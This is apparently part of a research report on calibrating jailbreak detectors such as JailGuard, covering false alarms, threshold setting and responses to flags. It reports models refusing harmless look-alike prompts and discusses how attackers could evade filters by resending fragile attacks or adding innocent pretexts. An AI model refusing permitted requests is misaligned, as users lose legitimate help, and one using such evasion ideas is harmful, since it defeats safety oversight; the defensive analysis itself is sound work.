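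### Repeating the unaltered input as a control

An operator could send several copies of the unaltered input alongside the variants and measure how much the answers differ without mutation. Let D_v be the mean distance between pairs of answers to the variants, and D_c the mean distance between pairs of answers to the unaltered copies, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. The detector then flags the input only if the difference

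E = D_v − D_c

exceeds a threshold. Means suit this purpose better than JailGuard's largest KL value, because they do not systematically rise or fall with the number of answers.

The table works through five invented cases with eight variants, eight unaltered copies and a threshold of 0.05.

| Input | D_v | D_c | E | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for group names, answers always differ | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 | Pass |
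| Factual question, one longer reply in each set | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | Pass |
| Colour question, half the variants lose the colour | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 | Flag |
| Attack that fails on half the variants but never when unaltered | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 | Flag |
| Attack that fails half the time even when unaltered | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 | Pass |

Without the control, the same threshold would flag all five inputs. The control removes the false positives caused by open-ended questions and by wording, but not the one caused by a mutation that changes the question. It also lets through an unreliable attack, which an attacker could resend until it worked.

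Random variation also limits what the control can establish. If only one of the sixteen answers is odd, there is a 50% chance that it came from a variant even if mutation has no effect, because it is equally likely to fall in either set. The table gives the corresponding probability for larger numbers of odd answers.

| Odd answers, all from the variants | Probability if mutation has no effect |
|---|---|
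| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 3.8% |

To keep this probability below 5%, an operator would have to require at least four odd answers before flagging a query. If an attack gets an odd answer on 25% of its variants and never when sent unaltered, a detector with that rule would catch it only 11% of the time, compared with 90% for a detector that flags on a single odd answer. The control therefore works best against fragile attacks and loses much of JailGuard's sensitivity to sturdy ones.

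Sending eight unaltered copies with every input raises the detector's queries per input from 8 to 16. When an input passes, the operator can save one query by showing the user an answer to one of the unaltered copies instead of generating another.

The detector can use fewer queries by sending the unaltered copies only after the variants trigger a flag. If attacks make up 1% of traffic, JailGuard would flag 2,134 of every 10,000 inputs at its published image rates. Checking those with eight unaltered copies each would add about 17,100 queries to the original 80,000, an increase of 21%. This version can only remove flags, so it cannot catch attacks that JailGuard missed.

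Gradient Cuff uses a related control, comparing refusal rates for the original and altered query. Hu and colleagues' results support such a control for refusal rates on text, but using one with a divergence score remains a proposal. To check their measurements, Jung and colleagues reran one complete setting on an open model and reproduced all 1,040 answers exactly. They do not report a similar check for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the changes in those models' answers may be unrelated to exposure.

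### Lower temperature and shorter answers

Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise, but not the disagreement that mutations cause. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned sampling off, and Wani and colleagues ranked the answer options by probability without generating text, and both still found that many answers changed. None of these studies measured how temperature affects a jailbreak detector's FPR, and Zhang and colleagues do not report JailGuard's performance at different temperatures.

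A temperature of zero also undermines the unaltered-input control. The model might give the same list of names for every unaltered copy of the Telegram request but a different list for each mutation. D_c would then be close to zero and D_v high, so the detector would flag the request. An operator who uses the control should leave sampling on and use the same temperature for both sets of queries.

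Asking for a short or fixed-form answer would help with the Antarctica question, where every correct reply could be "South". It would not help much with the Telegram request, because the model could still suggest a different name each time. Even single-letter answers can vary when the query is not mutated. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports low consistency when small models answer the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that variation at temperature zero affects the extracted answers as well as the full text.

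The instruction to answer briefly may also interfere with detection. A jailbreak that asks for detailed instructions might produce one harmless word on every variant, leaving the detector nothing to compare. Fixed-form answers are an established way to measure stability, but these studies don't test them in a jailbreak detector. They suit narrow applications, such as a service that only reads totals from receipts, better than a general chatbot.

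Comparing answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, would keep differences in wording from counting as different answers, without restricting how the model answers. It would still register most of the changes that Jung and colleagues measured, because those were changes in the final answer. When a change in exposure altered the answer, the two open models' new answers were correct only about 30% of the time.

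### Sending open-ended requests elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, an AI-based filter that would identify open-ended requests before JailGuard processes them. If the filter removed only harmless inputs that every mutator in the mixture misclassifies, it could lower the text FPR from 13.8% to 7.0% at best. The FPR might fall further if the filter also caught open-ended requests that one of the mutators happened to pass.

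The filter should send open-ended requests to another detector, since exempting them from checks would give attackers an easy way around JailGuard. A request for several ways to commit a crime is also open-ended, and an attacker could reword almost any harmful question as a request for suggestions. A single-pass detector would suit these requests because it does not depend on agreement between answers.

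A small model might also help identify image questions whose answers change easily. Exposure changed GPT-5.5's answers to 41 questions, and it also changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to 31 of them. But Qwen3-VL-8B's answers changed on nearly half of all the questions, so using it as a filter would divert many that GPT-5.5 answers consistently.

Changing the mutators is the remedy with the most direct evidence, because Zhang and colleagues tested each mutator on the same harmless prompts. Using punctuation insertion alone would cut the text FPR from 13.8% to 8.1%, but it would also cut recall from 86.1% to 65.7%. An operator could also match image mutations to the question, for example by avoiding greyscale when the user asks about colour. This is untested, and the detector would need to identify what the question depends on before altering the image.

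## Harmless inputs that resemble harmful requests

Answers to a harmless question can also disagree because the model sometimes refuses it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who compared SmoothLLM and Gradient Cuff on ten attacks, call such inputs pseudo-malicious. The words or images in these inputs resemble a harmful request, but the user wants nothing harmful. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives a text example from OpenAI in which a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

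*USB* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the user supplies a picture and asks for a speech advocating for "this". The request is harmless with the picture in the dataset but would be harmful with a picture of a terrorist attack. In typographic attacks, too, the image rather than the written prompt determines whether the request is harmful.

### Test sets

*XSTest* (2023) contains safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" It attributes unnecessary refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to particular words. *OR-Bench* contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts of this kind, in ten categories that models commonly refuse.

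For images, USB includes a set of harmless image-and-text pairs for measuring unnecessary refusals. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) offers an alternative, MMSafeAware, with 1,500 image-and-prompt pairs in 29 scenarios. Some are unsafe, and others are harmless but might seem unsafe to an overcautious model.

Not every model has trouble with these prompts. The *additional user study results* for ORFuzz, a tool for testing unnecessary refusals, show that models answered many of the XSTest and OR-Bench prompts appropriately. Refusals can also vary between configurations of the same model. *XSTest* reports that one configuration of Llama 2 readily explained how to blow up a balloon, while another called the question "not meaningful" and did not answer it.

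### How occasional refusals become frequent blocks

Suppose that the model refuses each variant of a harmless input with probability r, independently, and otherwise gives much the same helpful answer. Because JailGuard flags both mixed answers and unanimous refusals, one refusal is enough to flag the input, and the earlier formula for at least one odd answer applies:

P(flag) = 1 − (1 − r)^N.

This assumes that one refusal is different enough from the other answers to cross the threshold.

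If the input passes the detector, the model still has to answer the original query, and it may refuse that too. The fourth column of the table includes the chance of this refusal.

| Chance that the model refuses one query | Flagged, N = 4 | Flagged, N = 8 | Flagged or then refused, N = 8 | Flagged by a majority vote, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 8.6% | <0.1% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 37.0% | <0.1% |
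| 10% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 61.3% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 76.0% | 94.2% | 96.0% | 19.4% |

JailGuard therefore blocks far more of these inputs than the model alone would refuse. At r = 10%, a user who asks twice fails both times 1% of the time without a detector and 38% of the time with JailGuard.

The majority vote almost never flags a harmless input at r = 10%, but it is just as unlikely to flag an attack that fails on 10% of its variants. Both inputs produce the same pattern of refusals, so no rule that only counts refusals can separate them.

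Refusals can occur without mutation. JailGuard's random-insertion mutator has a 0.5% chance of inserting a mask marker after each character. The shopkeeper's question is 96 characters long, so the mutator would leave it unchanged about 62% of the time. Many of the variants would be exact copies, and any refusal of those copies would come from the model's own randomness. Mutation could still raise r, for example if translation garbled the part about owning a shop.

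If an operator knows only the average refusal rate, the formula gives an upper limit, because a minority of inputs may account for most of the refusals.

Zhang and colleagues' JailGuard paper gives one example of a sensitive-looking prompt that the detector handles well. A user asks for web code that displays a made-up conversation with a "fake chatbot". Two other defences blocked this request, but JailGuard's divergence stayed between 0.002 and 0.013, below the threshold, whichever mutator it used. One of those defences, which asks a language model to judge the prompt, also flagged a request for a list of red wines because it contained the word "bullets". That defence flagged 37.6% of all harmless prompts in the paper's dataset.

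The chatbot example fits the formula if the model never refuses the request, because r is then zero. It is weak evidence about prompts that the model occasionally refuses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts easily cause false positives in JailGuard, but they do not report a separate FPR for them.

### Measured rates on text

In June 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published false positive rates for several detectors on harmless inputs that resemble harmful requests, while presenting their own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). MTK tracks which prompts in a reference set lie closest to the input at each layer of the model. It needs access to the model's hidden states but no extra queries.

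Each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, based on 200 prompts from Dolly, an instruction dataset. The detectors were then tested on 500 OR-Bench prompts and 500 GCG attacks. SelfDefend asks GPT-3.5 whether a prompt is harmful. HSF, HiddenDetect and SaP use hidden states, and GradSafe uses gradients.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged |
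|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| Gradient Cuff | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |

A detector with a low FPR on ordinary prompts can still flag many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. SelfDefend flagged 4% of the Dolly prompts but more than half of the OR-Bench prompts. SmoothLLM's rate hardly changed, as the formula for a majority vote predicts, and with 500 prompts the difference between 6% and 4% could be chance. These SmoothLLM results conflict with its low AUROC elsewhere in the study, so they need repeating.

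The test also favours SmoothLLM because of how the prompts were filtered. Before testing, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed the OR-Bench prompts that the model refused because, they argued, no detector relying on the model's internals could classify them as harmless. If they asked each question once, a prompt that the model refuses 90% of the time had a 10% chance of staying in the test, while one that it refuses 10% of the time had a 90% chance. The filter would then have removed most of the prompts that a majority vote would flag and kept most of those that a detector reacting to a single refusal could wrongly flag. The text test did not include JailGuard.

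MTK also had an advantage because a quarter of the harmless prompts in its reference bank, 200 of 800, came from OR-Bench. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave the other detectors OR-Bench examples in a second test. SelfDefend's false positive rate on OR-Bench fell from 55% to 26% with no loss of recall. Gradient Cuff's rate fell from 12% to 8%, but its recall also fell, from 90% to 85%. SmoothLLM's rate fell from 4% to 2%, and its recall from 95% to 81%. SmoothLLM has no training stage, so it is unclear how the extra examples changed it.

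### Measured rates on images

The same study tested JailGuard on USB's harmless pairs and attacks from MM-SafetyBench, using eight variants and the default mixture of mutators. JailGuard flagged 44.5% of the harmless pairs on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 23.6% on Qwen-VL-Chat, two small open models.

JailDAM compares the input with a stored list of unsafe concepts. MirrorCheck generates a new image from a caption of the original and compares the two images. CIDER removes noise from the image and measures how its match with the text changes.

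The last column below is calculated from the published precision, using recall = FPR × precision / (1 − precision). This formula assumes equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, which the study reports using throughout.

| Detector | Harmless pairs flagged, Qwen-VL | Harmless pairs flagged, LLaVA | Precision, LLaVA | Implied recall, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 23.6% | 44.5% | 58.6% | 63% |
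| JailDAM | 21.4% | 27.1% | 62.4% | 45% |
| HiddenDetect | 11.5% | 23.4% | 57.7% | 32% |
| MirrorCheck | 18.3% | 21.0% | 76.9% | 70% |
| ECSO | 24.7% | 14.7% | 71.4% | 37% |
| CIDER | 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.9% | 2% |
| MTK | 7.3% | 1.4% | 95.4% | 29% |

JailGuard did badly on LLaVA, where MirrorCheck caught more attacks with fewer than half the false positives. But the gap between JailGuard's 44.5% false positive rate and MTK's 1.4% partly reflects how strictly each detector was set, since MTK caught only about 29% of the attacks on these figures. MTK's reference bank of 300 harmless examples also included 50 USB pairs.

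JailGuard's threshold in this test is uncertain too. The study describes a target of 5% false positives on ordinary inputs. Catching 63% of attacks at that setting would require an AUROC of at least 0.63 × 0.95 = 0.60, but the study reports 0.533 for JailGuard on the same model and attacks. If both the 63% and the 0.533 are correct, JailGuard must have flagged at least 15% of ordinary images.

Refusals alone could explain the 44.5%. If every flag came from a refusal and all inputs were alike, the formula would give r = 7% for LLaVA and 3% for Qwen-VL-Chat. However, the study does not report how often the models refused these inputs, and most of the ten USB examples it prints are open-ended requests for speeches, articles, a travel blog entry or suggestions. JailGuard tends to flag such requests even when the model never refuses. An operator repeating the test should record how many flagged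 inputs drew at least one refusal.

In November 2026, Jing and colleagues ran further false positive tests on SelfGuard, their own detector, all starting from the 218 image-and-question pairs of MM-Vet, a general benchmark. One test makes the questions unusual by adding template-style instructions, length or several steps of reasoning. Three others are in the appendix. One loosens the connection between image and text, another adds safety-sensitive wording, and the third gives the model a harmless role to play.

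| Detector | Unusual questions | Loosely matched image and text | Safety-sensitive wording | Harmless role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfGuard | 20.2% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| HiddenDetect-7B | 29.8% | 5.0% | 44.5% | 11.5% |
| HiddenDetect-13B | 26.6% | 4.6% | 54.1% | 8.7% |
| JailDAM | 34.9% | 30.3% | 81.7% | 33.9% |
| VLGuard-7B | 39.9% | – | – | – |

These tests don't include JailGuard, which appears only in the paper's main AUROC comparison, but they show that single-pass detectors have trouble with the same kind of input. In the appendix, safety-sensitive wording caused the most false positives for every detector. SelfGuard's false positive rate was five times as high with such wording as with loosely matched images. Another appendix test turned XSTest's safe prompts into images of text. HiddenDetect-7B had an AUROC of 0.17 on this test, so it usually scored the harmless images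 as more suspicious than the attacks.

The absolute rates are less dependable than the ranking of the input types. Jing and colleagues chose the thresholds using only 60 harmless and 60 harmful examples. JailDAM flagged 82% of their safety-sensitive questions but only 21–27% of the USB pairs in the MTK study, so an operator cannot assume that a rate measured on one test set will hold on another.

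### Filtering these inputs out

Zhang and colleagues suggest an AI-based filter for harmless prompts that seem toxic, as they do for open-ended ones, but have not tested it. This filter would be harder to build than one for open-ended prompts, which can be recognised without judging whether they are harmful. To exempt the shopkeeper, the filter has to classify a request about shoplifting as harmless. SelfDefend, which gives GPT-3.5 a similar task, wrongly flagged 55% of the OR-Bench prompts.

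Suppose that the filter exempts a share h of the harmless inputs that JailGuard would flag and a share a of the attacks that it would catch. The new rates are

FPR′ = (1 − h) × FPR and TPR′ = (1 − a) × TPR.

With h = 80% and a = 5%, JailGuard's FPR on the USB pairs would fall from 44.5% to 8.9%, and its recall from 63% to 60%. This trade would become less favorable once attackers began to aim for the exemption, because a would rise. An exempted input skips all eight variants, so an attacker would have to fool only the filter, and could try to do so by adding an innocent explanation to a fragile attack that JailGuard would otherwise catch.

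In the request about carrying valuables across a border, which JailGuard missed, the user already gives such an explanation by claiming to be writing a story. A filter that learned to accept explanations from shopkeepers and novelists would probably exempt this request, along with attacks that use the same explanation but are less robust to mutation.

A safer design would keep the variants and check the answers that are not refusals. The shopkeeper's question and an attack may each get one refusal in eight, but the shopkeeper's other seven answers contain advice on preventing theft, while the attack's contain usable criminal instructions. When JailGuard flags an input that gets both refusals and answers, the operator could send one of the answers to a judge. At JailGuard's published rates, if attacks made up 1% of traffic, this would add at most about 2,100 judge calls to the 80,000 variant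 queries for every 10,000 images.

The judge should not clear flags that involve no refusals, because a successful prompt injection can produce a harmless-looking answer such as "Not spam". This design is untested, and the operator would need to check that the judge does not refuse to read harmful answers.

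## Setting the threshold and estimating false alarms in real traffic

An operator can set θ by trying many values on labelled attacks and harmless inputs and keeping the one that classifies the most inputs correctly, as Zhang and colleagues did for JailGuard. This method doesn't control the false positive rate directly. To do that, the operator can instead decide what share of harmless inputs the detector may flag and calculate θ from harmless inputs alone.

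### Choosing θ for accuracy

Zhang and colleagues took a random 70% of their dataset and recorded accuracy, precision and recall for each mutator as θ rose from 0.001 to 1. Precision generally rose and recall fell. Accuracy climbed sharply at first and then declined slowly.

Most text mutators were most accurate with θ between 0.01 and 0.05, and accuracy stayed around 80% across the wide range from 0.01 to 0.1. With eight variants and one odd answer, a θ of 0.01 flags the odd answer when its similarity to the others is below about 0.81, while a θ of 0.1 flags it only below about 0.53.

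The false positive rate (FPR) can change substantially even when accuracy stays flat. Because 40% of the inputs in this dataset are attacks, raising θ leaves accuracy unchanged if it lowers the FPR by 10 percentage points and recall by 15. An operator who wants fewer false alarms could therefore try values near the top of the range first.

Image mutators did best in a narrower range of θ, from 0.01 to 0.03, and some of their accuracy curves were irregular. With the random mask, accuracy dropped sharply as θ rose and then recovered. Zhang and colleagues found that many attacks, but few harmless inputs, scored in the interval where accuracy dropped. The recovery implies that many harmless images score higher than those attacks. When a curve has two peaks, a slightly different sample of images could lead to a very different choice of θ.

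The published results include the tuning data. For text, the flat curve suggests that choosing θ on that data did little to inflate the results, although the mixture of mutators came from the same data. The image results are harder to judge because the 30% not used for tuning contains about 180 harmless images, so an FPR of 20.7% measured on those alone would have a margin of error of six percentage points.

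The most accurate θ also depends on how common attacks are. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks,

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR).

When 40% of inputs are attacks (π = 40%), lowering the threshold θ improves accuracy if recall rises more than 1.5 times as much as the false positive rate (FPR). With one attack per 1,000 inputs, recall would have to rise more than 999 times as much as the FPR.

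Missing an attack may be much worse than blocking a harmless question. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, the θ that is most accurate on JailGuard's dataset is the right choice if one missed attack is as bad as 666 false alarms (999 divided by 1.5), a ratio few operators would choose deliberately.

### Fixing the false positive rate instead

To calibrate a detector to a chosen FPR, written α, an operator can take these steps:

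1. Choose α before looking at any results on attacks.
2. Collect n harmless inputs from the traffic that the detector will handle.
3. Run the detector on them with the model, mutators, temperature and number of variants that it will use in service, and record each input's largest divergence.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Flag new inputs that score above it.

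Tehabsim and colleagues set their thresholds in essentially this way, at the (1 − α) quantile of harmless scores. With 600 harmless inputs and α = 5%, k is 571, so the threshold is the 571st-lowest score and at most 29 of the 600 can lie above it.

The n + 1 in the formula guarantees a limit on false positives. If a new harmless input comes from the same source as the sample, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lands above position k is at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is 30/601, or 4.99%, in the example. This limit holds for any score distribution and any detector, including one that never flags anything.

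This method is a form of split conformal prediction. Its main assumption is that the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026, *Conf-Guard*). Independent draws from an unchanging source meet this condition.

Operators should check whether a conformal guarantee limits false alarms or missed attacks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a conformal guarantee to limit false alarms from a system that monitors robots for failures. Conf-Guard, which ends a conversation when it detects a jailbreak, calibrates on malicious conversations instead, so its guarantee limits the share of attacks that get through but not false alarms.

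JailGuard flags an input whenever the model refuses all of its mutated variants, regardless of divergence, so raising θ cannot remove those flags. The operator should give such inputs an infinite score during calibration. If the model refuses all eight variants for 2% of harmless inputs, no value of θ can bring the FPR below 2%.

Scores with few possible values cause a different problem. Semantic entropy over eight answers cannot exceed 2.08, and an open-ended request may well reach that maximum. If more than 5% of harmless inputs do so, a target of 5% puts the threshold at 2.08, and the detector never flags anything. (JailGuard's KL score varies continuously, so ties are rare, but JailGuard flags scores equal to θ as well as those above it. The operator should set θ slightly above the score in position k.)

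### How many harmless inputs to collect

The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, so any one sample can give a threshold that is too low or too high. The table shows the range that contains the true FPR for 95% of samples, assuming independent inputs and no change in traffic.

| Harmless inputs used | Target 5% | Target 1% | Target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
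| 200 | 2.4–8.4% | 0.1–2.8% | Not possible |
| 1,000 | 3.7–6.4% | 0.5–1.7% | <0.01–0.37% |
| 10,000 | 4.6–5.4% | 0.8–1.2% | 0.05–0.17% |

A false-alarm target of 0.1% needs at least 999 inputs, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used 200 harmless prompts to set the 5% thresholds in their comparison of detectors, which is enough for a rough comparison at 5% but not for a much stricter target.

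After setting θ, the operator should measure the FPR on fresh harmless inputs. If the detector flags a share p of n inputs, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n ).

JailGuard raised 124 false alarms on 600 harmless images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 24% for the false alarm rate. On text, it raised 830 on 6,000 prompts, for an interval of 13.0% to 14.7%. These intervals account only for random variation in sampling from the same datasets, so they can't be used to predict the false alarm rate for other users.

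The formula fails when there are no false alarms, because it gives an interval of zero width. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n harmless inputs is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1%, this falls below 5% at n = 2,995. To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%, an operator therefore needs about 3,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms, which takes 24,000 queries at eight variants each. The requirement rises to about 4,700 inputs if there is one false alarm and about 6,300 if there are two.

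SALLIE (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) is a single-pass detector for text and images that compares a model's hidden states with those from stored harmless and malicious examples. In several tests it flagged none of 460 harmless images. Azov and colleagues calculate that such a result puts an upper limit of 0.8% on the false positive rate, eight times their target of 0.1%.

Repeated or related inputs also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Ten questions from each of 300 users are not 3,000 independent inputs, especially if a few users always ask for slogans or stories.

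Real traffic usually contains some attacks, which can distort a strict threshold set from it. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) looked for jailbreaks in prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They generated an answer to each prompt with the open model Mistral, ran a moderation tool on the answers, and read the 1,200 prompts whose answers it flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts, or 0.27%. The true number may be higher, because the search would probably have missed jailbreaks that failed against Mistral.

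At that rate, a sample of 10,000 inputs contains about 27 attacks. A target of 0.1% allows only nine scores above the threshold. If the detector gives attacks high scores, all nine could come from attacks, which would push θ far too high. At a target of 5%, 27 attacks among some 500 high scores would matter much less.

To remove attacks from the sample, the operator only needs to read the highest-scoring inputs, because only those affect the threshold. They start at the top of the list and remove attacks until enough harmless inputs remain above the cutoff. The operator must keep harmless inputs that look suspicious. Removing the shopkeeper's question about shoplifting, for example, would make the calibrated FPR lower than the one users experience.

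### When traffic differs from the sample

Collecting more calibration prompts does not help if they differ from real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK, the detector that tracks a prompt's neighbours across a model's layers, to an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from the instruction dataset Dolly. When they ran it on the non-attack prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, the FPR was 2.3 to 5.4 times the target across the four models.

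Azov and colleagues set a much stricter limit, choosing SALLIE's thresholds to miss as few attacks as possible while flagging no more than 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. They then tested SALLIE on different datasets.

| Detector and model | Input | Target FPR | FPR in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama 3 | Text | 5% | 11.6% |
| MTK, Llama 2 | Text | 5% | 23.6% |
| MTK, Vicuna | Text | 5% | 25.2% |
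| MTK, Mistral | Text | 5% | 27.2% |
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| SALLIE, Gemma-3 | Text | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| SALLIE, Gemma-3 | Images | 0.1% | 0% |
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.1% | 10.7% |

SALLIE's false positive rate on text with Gemma-3 was 60 times the target, although the validation set contained more than 14,000 harmless prompts. Nearly all of these prompts were exam-style questions from one benchmark. In the test, SALLIE flagged 11% of Dolly prompts, 7% of reading-comprehension questions and no hotel reviews. With Phi-3.5, it flagged 37% of the images from one small benchmark and 5% of those from another.

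Sampling error cannot explain gaps of this size. On images, the limit allowed at most one false alarm among 1,000 harmless validation inputs, which would normally mean a true FPR below 0.6%. The change of dataset is the more likely cause, although Azov and colleagues searched many combinations of settings on the validation data, which may have made the chosen ones look slightly too good. RCS-KCD, a rival detector they tuned to the same limit, did even worse in some tests, with an average FPR of 32% on text with Phi-3.5 and 34% on images with Gemma-3.

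MTK and SALLIE both use hidden states, so these errors may not be the same size for JailGuard. But JailGuard's scores also depend heavily on the kind of input. When Azov and colleagues ran it with its default thresholds, it flagged 1% of the hotel reviews and 14% of the Dolly prompts. On images, its FPR ranged from 7% to 20% across three benchmarks. A threshold calibrated on hotel reviews would be too low for general instructions.

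### Separate thresholds and recalibration

A single threshold for all traffic can meet its target FPR on average while giving some users a much higher one. If 90% of inputs are ordinary questions with an FPR of 1%, and 10% are photographed documents with an FPR of 20%, the overall FPR is 2.9%. An operator who can tell these kinds of input apart can calibrate θ separately for each, if each has a large enough sample. The obvious first division is between text and images. The next is by task, because a service that reads receipts will produce very different divergence scores from one that suggests party themes.

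Thresholds also need to differ between models. With its other settings fixed, SALLIE needed an image threshold of 0.61 on Gemma-4 and 0.92 on SmolVLM2 (its scores run from 0 to 1). On Gemma-4, lowering only the image threshold from the shared 0.90 to 0.61 raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.68 to 0.98. Recalibration failed for text on SmolVLM2, where no threshold met the 0.1% limit because too many harmless prompts scored as high as the attacks.

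Zhang and colleagues likewise advise users to tune JailGuard for their own system before deploying it. An operator should recalibrate after any change to the model, including updates by an outside provider, and after changes to the system prompt, temperature, mutators or embedding model. A new N also requires a new θ, since JailGuard's score depends on the number of answers. A change in who uses the service, such as a launch in another language, requires a new θ too.

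Recalibrating a detector can mean changing only its threshold. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) sets its limits on false alarms in advance and picks the smallest threshold that stays within them. To repeat the evaluation on a second split of the data, it recalculates the threshold by the same rule and keeps every other setting. Doing the same for detectors that compare answers to mutated queries avoids the temptation to loosen the limits after seeing how many attacks the detector misses.

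Between calibrations, the operator can track the share of inputs the detector flags without labeling any of them. If attacks make up at most 1% of traffic, the FPR cannot exceed the flagged share divided by 0.99. At 10,000 inputs a day and an FPR of 5%, the detector should flag about 500 harmless inputs, and the count would rarely exceed 565 by chance. A sustained rise means either harmless traffic has changed or an attack campaign has begun, and reading a sample of the flagged inputs should show which.

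Attacks change as well, and an operator cannot detect this by calibrating on harmless inputs. Piet and colleagues trained a text classifier on one month of data and left it unchanged for the next nine, during which the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At an FPR of 0.1%, recall over the whole period was 95.8% without retraining and 99.7% with weekly retraining on the classifier's own labels. In the last month of data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly. JailGuard has no classifier to retrain, but newer attacks may survive its mutations more often, so the operator should test recall on recent attacks at regular intervals, even when the FPR is steady.

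### What share of flags are attacks

Even a well-calibrated threshold can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare, because

precision = π × TPR / ( π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR ).

The table applies this to 100,000 inputs, using JailGuard's published recall of 88.25% on image inputs. The first three result columns assume one attack per 1,000 inputs, and the last uses the 0.27% attack rate that Piet and colleagues found in WildChat.

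| FPR | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Precision at 0.1% attacks | Precision at 0.27% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.7% | 88 | 20,679 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 88 | 4,995 | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 88 | 999 | 8.1% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 88 | 100 | 47% | 71% |

At its published image FPR, JailGuard would flag about 234 harmless inputs for every attack it caught. The lower rows are optimistic because they keep recall at 88.25%, but raising θ to reduce the FPR would also make JailGuard miss more attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, an adversarial-noise image scored only 0.05, so JailGuard would miss it if the image threshold were roughly doubled to just above 0.05.

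A flag multiplies the odds that an input is an attack by TPR/FPR. For JailGuard on images, this ratio is about 4.3, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into 1 to 234. For half of all flags to be attacks, the ratio would have to be 999. If a stricter threshold lowered the TPR to 50%, the FPR would have to be about 0.05%.

### Responding to a flag

The acceptable FPR depends on what happens to a flagged input. JailGuard is designed to block flagged inputs, which stops detected attacks but leaves harmless users without an answer when their inputs are wrongly flagged. Blocking also shows an attacker that an attempt failed, and the earlier results for PAIR against Gradient Cuff show that some attacks can use this feedback. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, blocking is hard to justify unless the FPR is close to 0.1%.

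Ending the whole conversation is a harsher response and requires a different calibration. With an FPR of 5% per message and independent errors, about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations would trigger at least one flag. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* handles the equivalent problem by calibrating on complete robot runs, so its limit applies to the chance of a false alarm at any point in a run. An operator could similarly record the highest score in each harmless conversation and set the threshold at a quantile of those scores.

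A gentler option is to generate a new answer under stricter safety instructions. ECSO, a defence that Zhang and colleagues compared with JailGuard, was designed to regenerate a safer response when it detects harm. A harmless user then gets an answer, though it may be overcautious. Showing the user one of the eight existing answers would require less computation but would be unsafe, because if an attack fails on a quarter of its variants, a randomly chosen answer is harmful 75% of the time.

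The operator can also send flagged inputs to a second detector and block only those that both detectors flag. This adds computation and delay only for flagged inputs. If JailGuard flags 5% of harmless inputs and the operator wants to block no more than 0.1%, the second detector can flag at most 2% of the harmless inputs it receives. Its published FPR is a poor guide to whether it will meet this limit, because the harmless inputs it receives are ones JailGuard has already misclassified. Calibrating the second detector on 1,000 such inputs would require running JailGuard on about 20,000 harmless inputs. Recall also falls, since an attack has to trigger both detectors to be blocked.

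Piet and colleagues built a text system on this principle. A moderation tool first checks whether the model's answer is harmful, because the remaining steps take too much computation to run on every input. If the answer is harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, and the system tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. It reports a jailbreak if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. At an FPR of 1%, the system caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts.

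A sensible way to start is to log flags without acting on them. This stops no attacks, but it doesn't disrupt users, and the operator can use a few weeks of recorded scores to set θ. Reviewing every flag soon becomes impractical, however. At an FPR of 5%, analysts would have to read about 5,080 flagged inputs out of 100,000 to find 88 attacks. A random sample of 500 flags would contain about nine attacks, enough for a rough estimate of precision.

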